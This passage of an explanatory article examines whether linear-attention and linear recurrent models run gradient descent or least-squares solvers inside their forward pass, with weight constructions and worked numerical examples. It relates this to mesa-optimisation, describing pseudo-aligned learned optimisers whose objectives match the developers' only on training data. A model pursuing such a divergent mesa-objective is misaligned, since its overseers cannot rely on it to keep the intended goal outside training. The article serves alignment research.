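# Do linear-attention and linear recurrent models learn inner optimisation algorithms, and what does that mean for mesa-optimisation?

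## Linear attention, in-context learning and mesa-optimisation

Linear attention lets a neural network process a sequence, such as a text, while storing what it has read in one matrix of fixed size. The network updates this matrix at every step and uses it to make the next prediction. Linear attention belongs to a wider family called linear recurrent models, whose memory is updated by a rule that is linear in the memory itself. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture used in most large language models, also belongs to this family.

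*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the AI safety term "mesa-optimisation" for the case in which training produces a model that itself runs an optimisation process, possibly with a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. Some of the matrix updates in linear attention are mathematically steps of gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. A network with linear attention could therefore be fitting a small model to the data in its prompt while it runs. This leaves open whether trained networks do so. If they do, whether that is mesa-optimisation in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends a good deal on definitions.

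### Next-token training and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in the form of vectors. In training, the model receives the first *t* tokens of a text and predicts token *t* + 1. A loss function scores the prediction, with lower numbers for better ones, and gradient descent changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss. For sequences of continuous vectors the usual loss is squared error. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers on such sequences by minimising

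$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left\|e_{t+1}-f_t(e_{1:t},\theta)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $e_{1:t}$ the tokens so far and $f_t$ the model's prediction, and the expectation is over training sequences. After training, $\theta$ is fixed, so anything the model learns from a new sequence must be stored in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes.

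In a transformer, attention is the component that carries information from one position to another. From each token's vector $x_t$ the attention layer computes three others, by multiplying with three trained matrices: a query $q_t=W_Qx_t$, a key $k_t=W_Kx_t$ and a value $v_t=W_Vx_t$. The key works as a label, the value as the content filed under that label, and the query as the label to look up. The layer takes the dot product of the current query with every key so far. It then applies the softmax, which exponentiates these scores and rescales them to sum to one, and it returns the average of the values under those weights:

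$$y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_i\,\frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)}.$$

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) shows why this is useful with a sentence that opens with "Hakuna Matata" and later repeats "Hakuna". A layer that has stored "Matata" as the value for the key "Hakuna" can complete the phrase, even if it never occurred in training. But a key and a value computed from the same token cannot link two different words, so an earlier layer has to copy neighbouring tokens into one vector, a step known as token binding.

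A softmax attention layer must store every past key and value, so its memory grows with the length of the text and its total computation grows with the square of the length.

### Dropping the softmax

If the layer uses the raw dot products as weights, the formula becomes a plain product of matrices and vectors, and the brackets can move:

$$y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}v_ik_i^\top\Big)q_t.$$

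The sum on the right no longer involves the query. It is a matrix with one row for each entry of a value and one column for each entry of a key, and the layer can build it up token by token, starting from zero:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_tq_t.$$

After adding $v_tk_t^\top$ to its state, the layer can discard both vectors. It is therefore a recurrent network, with a state of constant size and a constant amount of work per token. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, used this rearrangement to build the "linear transformer", and reported speeds up to 4,000 times those of ordinary transformers when predicting very long sequences one element at a time. Their version first passes keys and queries through a fixed function, and still divides by a running total so that the weights sum to one. Later models mostly omit the division because, as Wang and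 colleagues note, it made training unstable.

"Linear" here means that compute grows linearly with sequence length and that the update acts linearly on $S$. The layer's output is not linear in its input, because it multiplies the value, key and query together, and all three depend on the tokens. A learning rule requires this kind of product.

### Fast weights

The read-out $S_tq_t$ is itself a one-layer neural network with weight matrix $S_t$. Its weights change at every token, so the literature calls them fast weights. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are slow weights because only training changes them. The idea is older than the transformer. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) described a pair of networks in which the first learns to produce weight changes for the second. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber,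 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to such a system, apart from the normalising division.

As a fixed-size memory fills up, its stored items begin to interfere with each other. For example, suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers, so that $S$ has one row. Storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 under the key (0, 1) gives $S$ = (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 3. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first, $S$ becomes (6, 4) and the same query returns 6. Only orthogonal keys avoid this interference, and a *d*-dimensional space can hold at most *d* of them, which is the capacity limit that Schlag and colleagues identified. Softmax attention separates large numbers of stored items far more sharply, and Irie and Gershman (2025) accordingly report in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*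 that the plain linear transformer performs well below the standard one in practice.

Most successors keep the recurrence and change the update. RetNet and Mamba-2 multiply the old matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding to it, so that old entries fade. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues proposed in the same paper, uses an update known as the delta rule. It retrieves the value that the memory already returns for the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and adds only the difference.

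### Regression, gradient descent and least squares

A rule that changes a network's weights in response to data is a learning rule, so it makes sense to compare $S_t$ with what a standard learning algorithm would produce from the same data. The standard test case is linear regression. Given *N* inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, the task is to find a matrix $W$ such that $Wx_i$ comes close to $y_i$. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, write the squared-error loss, and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to $W$, as

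$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The step multiplies each example's error by its input, adds up the results, and moves $W$ in the opposite direction. If $W$ starts at zero, the change is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$. Up to a constant, this is the memory of linear attention with inputs as keys and targets as values.

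One step seldom minimises the loss. For the two overlapping pairs, a single step from zero gives the crowded memory (6, 4) if the constant is 1, and this predicts 6 where the target is 3. The least-squares weights, which minimise the loss, are (3, 4). They fit both pairs exactly, predicting 3 for one and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the other.

In practice one usually adds a regulariser, a penalty on large weights that steadies the solution when data are few or noisy. Minimising $\frac12\sum_i\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ gives

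$$W^*=\Big(\sum_i y_ix_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the penalty moves the solution of the example from (3, 4) to about (2.2, 1.8). The first factor in the formula is again the linear-attention memory. The second corrects for overlap among the inputs. Linear attention lacks this correction, and Wang and colleagues attribute its weak performance to that omission.

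Learning can also proceed in batch or online. A batch step computes the gradient from all the data at once, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) use this property as a test on real language models in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. An online learner takes one step per example, using only that example's loss, so order matters. In the two-pair example, suppose the weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1. If the pair with target 3 comes first, the weights go to (3, 0) and then to (4.92, 2.56), which fits the second pair but no longer fits the first as well. In the opposite order, they go straight to (3, 4) and stay there.

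The additive update of linear attention can be described as either batch or online descent. $S_t$ is the result of one batch step from zero on the squared error over all pairs so far. It is also the result of online descent on a different loss, $-v_t^\top Sk_t$, as von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *MesaNet*. That second loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as $S$ grows. Irie and Gershman tabulate nine update rules with a loss for each. Finding *some* loss that an update descends is therefore easy, and on its own it is little evidence that a network is solving a problem.

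### In-context learning

In-context learning means getting better at a task from data in the prompt, with no change to the trained parameters. A prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", and then give "goodbye" alone. A capable language model continues in French, though nothing in the prompt mentions translation. The term comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3. In a passage quoted in The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Brown and colleagues used it for an "inner loop" within the model's processing of a sequence, with training as the outer loop.

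Researchers define in-context learning differently. Shen and colleagues use the term narrowly, for tasks where a model sees a handful of worked examples and then a new case. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, include any sequence task in which earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions. Their definition covers following an instruction, working out what a pronoun refers to and, as a minimal case, repeating a novel item after a delay. Nearly all the theory of in-context learning as gradient descent concerns the narrow sense, and mostly regression, so its results may leave much of what language models do with their prompts unexplained.

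Neither definition specifies a mechanism, but next-token training at least has the right form to produce one. After each prediction, the model receives the correct token as its next input, so it gets feedback on each guess one step later. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, Irie and Gershman compare this with metalearning, in which a system trains on many tasks to get better at learning new ones, and for that reason they find in-context learning in language models unsurprising. Their argument explains why some learning procedure should appear, but not which one.

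### Optimisers, mesa-optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, so good results alone do not satisfy it. They give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching beforehand. Most image classifiers are similar, because they were optimised by training but do not run an optimisation process themselves.

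Training is an optimiser by this definition, since it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. Its criterion is the base objective, which is the loss or reward that the developers chose. The base optimiser may sometimes find a model that is itself an optimiser. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below", a counterpart to *meta*), and the criterion by which it selects its outputs is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance during training, and no programmer specifies it. They also warn that the mesa-optimiser is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside the network.

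Since nobody chooses the mesa-objective directly, it can differ from the base objective. Making the two agree is the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the developers want. A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere.

The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes for a reward at the door, where every door in training is red. In those mazes, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, go just as competently to the red objects, or get lost. Getting lost would be a failure of capability, not alignment. If the agent goes to the red objects, its navigation skill has carried over to the new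 maze but the intended objective has not.

In linear attention, the base optimiser is the gradient descent that sets $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and the base objective is the next-token loss. The candidate mesa-optimiser is a network whose fast-weight updates fit a regression to the prompt, and the candidate mesa-objective is the loss of that regression. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ability to store and recall intermediate results would make mesa-optimisation more likely, and they named recurrent networks as a simple example. They also conceded that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, so it is disputed whether a few fixed steps of descent count as search.

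### Expressible, learned and built-in optimisers

To say that a network "implements gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

An optimiser is *expressible* in an architecture if some setting of the weights would run it. This can be proved by construction, writing down the matrices and checking the algebra, without any experiments. But a construction does not show that training ever finds those matrices. Hubinger and colleagues drew a similar distinction between a model's capacity (the set of algorithms it can represent) and reachability (how hard it is for the base optimiser to find a particular one). Much of Shen and colleagues' criticism is that earlier papers used evidence of expressibility to support claims about real language models.

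An optimiser is *learned* if training produced it. A proof that gradient descent converges to the relevant weights can support this claim, under the proof's assumptions, and so can studying trained models. In their section headings, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues distinguish what linear self-attention "can" emulate from what trained transformers "do" mimic. To support the second claim, they compare trained weights and predictions with those of actual gradient descent.

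Matching predictions are the weakest evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm. In the two-pair example above, online descent in the lucky order and exact least squares end at the same weights, (3, 4), so they then give the same prediction for every query. To distinguish candidate algorithms, researchers have to vary the data until the algorithms' predictions differ, or examine the network's internals. Probes, simple models fitted to read a quantity off the activations, can show that the quantity is present, but showing that the network uses it takes an intervention. Researchers change the quantity, or the step that computes it, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network runs the algorithm.

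The training data also limit the claim. A network trained only on regression problems can be expected to learn a regression algorithm, and finding one there does not show that training on ordinary text would also produce one.

An optimiser is *built-in* if engineers wrote it into the layer. DeltaNet takes a gradient step at every token whatever its slow weights are, and the Mesa layer of von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues calls a numerical solver to find the regularised least-squares solution. The layer's equations are enough to show that these computations take place, but not what they are for, because training still determines the keys and values, and with them the regression problem that the layer solves. Finding out what they are for requires the same experiments as it does for a learned optimiser.

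Hubinger and colleagues treated hard-coded optimisation as separate from mesa-optimisation, and suggested that it might even reduce the pressure on training to produce its own optimiser. Later authors use the term less consistently. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues reserve "mesa-optimizer" for a mechanism learned in training, while Irie and Gershman extend the idea to layers with an explicit solver. Despite its name, the Mesa layer contains a hand-designed optimiser.

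## Weight constructions: which learning algorithms a linear layer can run

The best-known proof that linear attention can express gradient descent comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which von Oswald and colleagues first posted in December 2022. The memory of plain linear attention equals the result of one gradient step from zero weights, up to a constant. To run gradient descent for longer, a network must also be able to start from nonzero weights and use the errors left after the first step to take a second.

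### Moving the targets instead of the weights

Suppose a gradient step changes the regression weights from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$. The error on example $i$ is then $(W+\Delta W)x_i-y_i$. Grouping the terms differently gives

$$L(W+\Delta W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|Wx_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)\right\|^2.$$

Changing the weights by $\Delta W$ produces the same errors as keeping them fixed and replacing each target $y_i$ with $y_i-\Delta Wx_i$. This suits a transformer, which cannot change its trained matrices while it processes a prompt but adds something to every token vector at every layer.

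In the construction, each token $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$ stacks an input on top of its target. The query token is $(x_q,-W_0x_q)$, where $W_0$ is the starting value of the weights. It carries minus the initial prediction in the place where a target would be. The layer adds $P\sum_i v_i(k_i^\top q_j)$ to token $j$, where $P$ is one more trained matrix, the output projection. von Oswald and colleagues set the matrices, in blocks for the input part and the target part, to

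$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\W_0&-I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\frac{\eta}{N}\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&I\end{pmatrix}.$$

Keys and queries now keep the input and drop the target, so the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value of token $i$ has zeros in its input part and the current error, $W_0x_i-y_i$, in its target part. What the layer adds to the target part of token $j$ is

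$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j=-\Delta W\,x_j,$$

which is exactly the required change. The query token ends up with $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_q$ in its target part, and flipping the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step. The fast-weight matrix $\sum_i v_ik_i^\top$ holds the gradient itself, multiplied by $N$.

Only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, so many settings of the four matrices do the same thing. The step size is part of $P$, so training could tune it to the kind of task the model usually gets. The keys and values must come only from the examples, not from the query token. With $W_0=0$, including the query would do no harm in the first layer, because its target part is zero. In later layers that part holds the negative of the running prediction, which would act as the label of an extra example. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context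 learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) points out that the original account left out this problem.

### Three layers on three examples

In this example, the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), which follow the rule $y=2x$, and the query is 3. The loss is averaged over the pairs as above, the step size is 0.25 and the starting weight is 0.

In the first layer, the query's attention scores are 3 × 1 = 3, 3 × 2 = 6 and 3 × (−1) = −3. The values are minus the targets: −2, −4 and 2. The products add up to −6 − 24 − 6 = −36, and multiplying by 0.25/3 gives −3. The prediction is the negative of this, 3. The weight has moved from 0 to 1, so the same layer also subtracts each of the three examples' inputs from its target.

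| | Target part, x = 1 | Target part, x = 2 | Target part, x = −1 | Query's target part | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The exact answer is 6, and each layer halves the distance to it. All three layers can have identical matrices because the targets now contain only the remaining prediction errors, so a further step on them is the next step of gradient descent on the original problem. Ding and colleagues proved that, if all the examples can attend to one another, the target part of token $j$ after any number of layers $l$ equals $y_j-w^{(l)}x_j$, where $w^{(l)}$ is the result of $l$ gradient steps from zero.

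### Predicting the next token

In ordinary sequence prediction nobody labels some vectors as inputs and others as targets. Each vector is the target for the one before it and then becomes the input for the one after. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues adapt the construction to this case. For a sequence of vectors $s_1,s_2,\dots$, the regression problem at position $t$ is to find a matrix $\Phi$ that maps each past vector to its successor:

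$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac12\left\|s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\right\|^2.$$

Their Proposition 1 assumes tokens with three parts, $e_t=(\Phi_0s_t,\;s_t,\;s_{t-1})$. These are an initial prediction of the next vector, the current vector and the previous one. The weight product $PW_V$ has two nonzero blocks, $\eta I$ and $-\eta\Phi_0$, and the only nonzero block of $W_K^\top W_Q$ is an identity matrix. For a past token $e_i$ and the present token $e_t$, the blocks are placed so that

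$$PW_V\,e_i=\big(\eta\,(s_i-\Phi_0s_{i-1}),\;0,\;0\big),\qquad e_i^\top\big(W_K^\top W_Q\big)\,e_t=s_{i-1}^\top s_t.$$

The second product compares the *previous* vector in a past token with the *current* vector in the present one to give the score $s_{i-1}^\top s_t$. The first product takes the error $s_i-\Phi_0s_{i-1}$ from each past token, scales it by $\eta$ and writes it into the prediction part. The layer does not change the other two parts of the token. The prediction part becomes $\Phi_1s_t$, where $\Phi_1=\Phi_0-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)$. This is the forecast of a model that has taken one gradient step on everything seen so far.

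For the sequence 1, 2, 4, with $\Phi_0=0$ and $\eta=0.1$, the third token attends to two pairs. The pair (1, 2) contributes 0.1 × 2 × (1 × 4) = 0.8 and the pair (2, 4) contributes 0.1 × 4 × (2 × 4) = 3.2. The forecast is their sum, 4, whereas the doubling rule gives 8. The layer does this computation at every position in parallel, with a separate loss $L_t$ for each.

The current vector is both the target of the last training pair and the input for the new prediction, so the previous vector must be in the same token. In a sequence of single vectors, each token holds only one vector, so an earlier layer would have to perform the token binding.

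### Why stacked causal layers drift from gradient descent

A next-token model is causal, meaning that attention at position $j$ reaches only tokens 1 to $j$. A linear recurrent model that reads its input once from left to right is always causal. For one layer this makes no difference to the construction, since position $j$ takes a correct gradient step on the first $j$ examples. The second layer is where it goes wrong. The next step at position $j$ requires the errors that the weights at position $j$ make on all earlier examples. But the token of example $i$ contains the error of the weights at position $i$, which come from the first $i$ examples only. Ding and colleagues write the resulting update as

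$$w_j^{(l)}=w_j^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{j}\left(y_i-w_i^{(l-1)}x_i\right)x_i^\top,$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples. Gradient descent would have $w_j$ inside the bracket instead of $w_i$. In the three-pair example, two causal layers predict 4.875 instead of 4.5. This happens to be nearer to 6, since the stale errors are too large and push the weight further in the right direction.

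With more than one input dimension, the discrepancy can be permanent. Ding and colleagues proved that, as layers are added, the weights at each position converge to the result of *online* gradient descent, which makes one pass through the examples and takes a step of size $1/\|x\|^2$ on each. For the two overlapping pairs from the previous section, with the pair whose target is 3 first, infinitely many causal layers give the weights (4.92, 2.56) instead of the least-squares weights (3, 4). Because the step does not shrink from one example to the next, even an unlimited supply of examples does not guarantee the optimal weights.

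Ding and colleagues also ran the constructed weights on noiseless regression problems with 16-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. With full attention among the examples, the error on new queries fell steadily with every layer, but with causal attention it stayed above 0.1. Even with unlimited layers, the causal version needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01, and it did worse when the inputs did not average to zero.

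### Approximating the inverse matrix

Proposition 2 of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* avoids the bias by working on the query and leaving the examples' errors alone. The regularised least-squares prediction for the next vector is

$$\Phi_t^*s_t=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_{i+1}s_i^\top\Big)A_t^{-1}s_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_is_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

Linear attention supplies only the first factor. If earlier layers replace $s_t$ with $A_t^{-1}s_t$, a single gradient step from zero gives the exact solution. Rescaling a problem so that gradient descent needs fewer steps is called preconditioning.

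Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it cannot invert a matrix outright. It can, however, sum a series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2, $1/a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots$, and the same identity holds for matrices whose eigenvalues lie in that range, where it is called the Neumann series. Each partial sum follows from the last:

$$z^{(0)}=s_t,\qquad z^{(k+1)}=s_t+(I-A_t)\,z^{(k)}.$$

Most of the computation in this step is the sum $\sum_i s_i(s_i^\top z^{(k)})$. This is linear attention with the past vectors as both keys and values and $z^{(k)}$ as the query, so one layer can add one term. The keys and values are the raw data at every layer, so no position depends on another position's incomplete fit, and the causal bias does not arise.

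When the eigenvalues are too large, multiplying by a step size can shrink them. In the three-pair example without a penalty, $A$ is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and multiplying it by 0.25/3 gives 0.5. The series then contributes 3, 1.5 and 0.75 to the prediction, and the running totals of 3, 4.5 and 5.25 match the earlier gradient-descent predictions. In general, the first $k$ terms of the rescaled series sum to the result of $k$ gradient steps from zero, so the truncated series runs ordinary gradient descent in a way that still works with causal attention.

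von Oswald and colleagues then replace the series with Chebyshev iteration, which reaches a given accuracy in fewer layers:

$$z^{(k+1)}=z^{(k)}+\alpha_k\left(s_t-A_tz^{(k)}\right)+\beta_k\left(z^{(k)}-z^{(k-1)}\right).$$

With $\alpha_k=1$ and $\beta_k=0$, this is the Neumann recursion. The added term carries over part of the previous change, like momentum in ordinary optimisation, and the constants can differ from layer to layer. The token must now store the last two approximations as well as the previous vector. As layers are added, the output approaches the regularised least-squares prediction, which the Mesa layer is designed to compute in one layer.

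### GD++ and fast convergence

In the worked example, a step size of 0.5 would have reached the answer in one layer, because the loss for one-dimensional inputs has a single curvature that one step size can match. With several dimensions, the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and a step small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress in the shallow ones. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, measures how severe this problem is.

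GD++, a variant of gradient descent from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, reduces this ratio by transforming the inputs while it updates the targets. Writing $X$ for the matrix whose columns are the example inputs, each layer also applies

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^\top)\,x_j.$$

This needs only two changes to the block matrices. The upper left block of $W_V$ becomes $I$, so that values carry the inputs as well as the errors, and the upper left block of $P$ becomes $-\gamma I$. Every token, including the query, undergoes the same transformation, so inputs and targets are still linearly related.

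The transformation changes a curvature $\mu$ to $\mu(1-\gamma\mu)^2$. With $\gamma=0.1$, curvatures of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44, and the condition number falls from 4 to about 1.8. Setting $\gamma=0.25$ would reduce the larger curvature to zero and erase that direction from the data, so $\gamma$ has to suit the problems the model will be used on. Von Oswald and colleagues compare the transformation to a Neumann series cut off very early.

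Over several layers, GD++ converges faster than plain gradient descent. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that it is a second-order method, like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. With suitably chosen constants, GD++ needs only on the order of $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\epsilon)$ layers to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ on a problem with condition number $\kappa$. Doubling the number of correct digits then takes a constant number of extra layers, while plain gradient descent has to double its number of steps. GD++ is faster because each layer computes its transformation from inputs that earlier layers have already transformed, so the degree of the polynomial in the original data grows exponentially with depth. The proof lets all the examples attend to one another, so it does not carry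 over directly to a model that reads from left to right.

### Reading any linear transformer as preconditioned descent

The results so far concern particular weights. Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved a theorem about *all* linear transformers without feed-forward layers or normalisation. Given tokens $(x_i,y_i)$ with single numbers as targets, the target part after any layer has the form

$$a\,y_i-w^\top x_i$$

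for the examples and $-w^\top x_q$ for the query. The number $a$ and the vector $w$ depend on the prompt in complicated nonlinear ways, but they are the same for every example. One can therefore read $w$ as the weight vector of a linear regression model that the network revises from layer to layer.

If the matrices are also diagonal, the revisions resemble gradient descent with momentum:

$$u\leftarrow(1-\beta)u+\nabla f(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w-\eta u.$$

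Here $f$ is the squared error of the current model. In the exact version, matrices that depend on the data replace $\beta$ and $\eta$, and the update of $w$ includes another gradient term. Each layer performs preconditioned descent in this sense.

Diagonal layers can also multiply every target by a factor that depends on the sum of the squared targets, which GD++ does not do. This lets them shrink predictions more when the data look noisier, which is roughly the right response to noise of unknown strength. For $n$ examples with standard normal inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best regularised solution is close to the least-squares solution multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.8 for 20 examples and a noise variance of 5. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also includes a lemma that linear attention can run various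 other regression algorithms.

The theorem is limited evidence for an inner optimiser because it holds for every setting of the weights, including random ones. A vector $w$ therefore exists even in a network whose predictions get worse at each layer. The momentum-like form also doesn't fix the signs of the steps, so a layer of that form can just as well increase the loss. The theorem is more informative about what these networks cannot do. Since their outputs stay linear in the inputs, Vladymyrov and colleagues showed that no such network can compute even the square of an input coordinate. With many more examples than dimensions, the cosine similarity between the network's outputs and the true squares is at most 0.1 with high probability.

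### Akyürek's construction from elementary operations

A month before the one-layer construction, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a longer proof in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. They used a standard transformer, with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, and put inputs and targets in separate tokens. Their proof resembles writing a program. It starts with four operations, each of which a single transformer layer can carry out: copying numbers from one token to a later one, multiplying two matrices stored within a token, dividing by a stored number, and taking a linear combination plus a constant.

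Their first theorem concerns a gradient step on a single example with a penalty on large weights,

$$w'=w-2\alpha\left(x_i\,w^\top x_i-y_ix_i+\lambda w\right).$$

The formula shows what the program has to do. It must bring $y_i$ into the same token as $x_i$, compute $w^\top x_i$, subtract the target, multiply by the input, update $w$ and finally apply the result to the query. A fixed number of layers is enough, with a width proportional to the input dimension $d$. Ding and colleagues put the cost at eight layers with four attention heads, and regard it as a loose upper bound. The second theorem covers one step of a different algorithm, which solves regularised least squares exactly by updating the inverse matrix one example at a time. By the Sherman–Morrison identity, an example with input $x$ changes the current inverse $B$ to

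$$B-\frac{(Bx)(Bx)^\top}{1+x^\top Bx}.$$

This step needs a width proportional to $d^2$, because the token has to hold a whole matrix.

An architecture that can copy, multiply, divide and add can run a great many algorithms, so it is unsurprising that gradient descent is one of them. The one-layer construction is less general, but it gives a much more precise prediction because it specifies a few block matrices that researchers can compare with those of a trained layer. Von Oswald and colleagues make this point, noting that it is unclear whether training ever finds weights like Akyürek's.

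### State-space models and the local window

State-space models such as Mamba also update a memory linearly, but the constructions above rely on tokens that already contain both an input and its target. *Learning in the Recurrent State* (Tian, Sushma and colleagues, 2024) starts from the sequence $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$ with one vector per token. A layer that forms its key and value from a single token can store products of an input with itself or of a target with itself, but not the product $y_tx_t^\top$ that the gradient requires. To read out a prediction, the layer also needs the next input, $x_{t+1}$, which arrives one token after $y_t$.

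Their solution is to give the layer a sliding window of three tokens that moves on by two at a time, so that it sees $(x_t,y_t,x_{t+1})$ together. The update and output are

$$Z_t=Z_{t-1}+y_tx_t^\top,\qquad o_t=\frac{\eta}{t}\,Z_t\,x_{t+1}.$$

On the three worked pairs, the state goes from 2 to 10 to 12, and the output for the query is (0.25/3) × 12 × 3 = 3, the same as after one layer of the earlier construction. A 3 × 3 matrix of mixing weights determines which of the nine possible products of tokens in the window enter the memory. The construction sets one weight to 1 and the other eight to 0. With a window of one token, the layer reduces to ordinary linear attention.

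The window thus binds tokens together, which otherwise takes a separate attention layer. For inputs and targets of dimension $f$, the construction has on the order of $f^2$ trainable parameters, while a generic recurrent network that imitates linear attention can need on the order of $f^4$. When Tian and colleagues removed either the window or the multiplication by the next input from trained versions, the loss roughly doubled. The window is a special case of the short convolutions that many existing state-space models use to mix neighbouring tokens.

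For further steps, the layer keeps a second running sum, $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. It can then use the two sums to compute the gradient at the weights the previous layer has reached. Because both sums contain only raw examples, this version avoids the causal bias, as the Neumann series does.

Tian and colleagues offer the layer as a design and do not claim that existing recurrent models contain the mechanism. They describe it as mesa-optimisation "built in by construction", but this usage is loose, because the layer takes a gradient step only if training gives its mixing weights and projections the right values. The layer can express the optimiser, and its design makes the optimiser easy for training to find, whereas DeltaNet has its optimiser built in.

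### How far the assumptions can be relaxed

The main assumptions are a convenient token format, attention without the softmax, and a linear model with squared error. von Oswald and colleagues show that each can be relaxed to some extent. If inputs and targets arrive in alternate tokens, one attention layer can merge them, given a code for each token's position. Each token's key encodes its own position and its query encodes the next position, so the layer copies in the contents of the next token. Two softmax heads can approximate linear attention because, for small scores, the exponential is roughly one plus the score, and subtracting one head from the other cancels the ones.

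A feed-forward network before the attention layer extends the construction to nonlinear problems. It maps each input to features $m(x)$, and the attention layer then performs gradient descent on $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\|Wm(x_i)-y_i\|^2$. The features are learned in training and do not change with the prompt's examples, so the inner learner still fits only a linear model on top of them.

The squared-error assumption is harder to relax. The gradient of squared error depends on the error $Wx_i-y_i$, which is linear in the prediction, so subtracting $\Delta Wx_i$ from the target gives exactly the error after the update. Language models train on cross-entropy, where the error involves a softmax of the prediction, so this subtraction no longer works. Tian and colleagues note that the gradient still has the right form, a sum of errors times inputs, but their exact construction for cross-entropy requires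 the error to be already available within the window.

None of these extensions establishes which weights a model actually has. Akyürek and colleagues present their theorems as bounds on the size a network needs to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. The one-layer architecture can also express gradient *ascent* as easily as descent, by reversing the sign of $P$. On the three worked pairs, the reversed layer predicts −3, then −7.5, then −14.25.

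## Proofs about training: when gradient descent finds these weights

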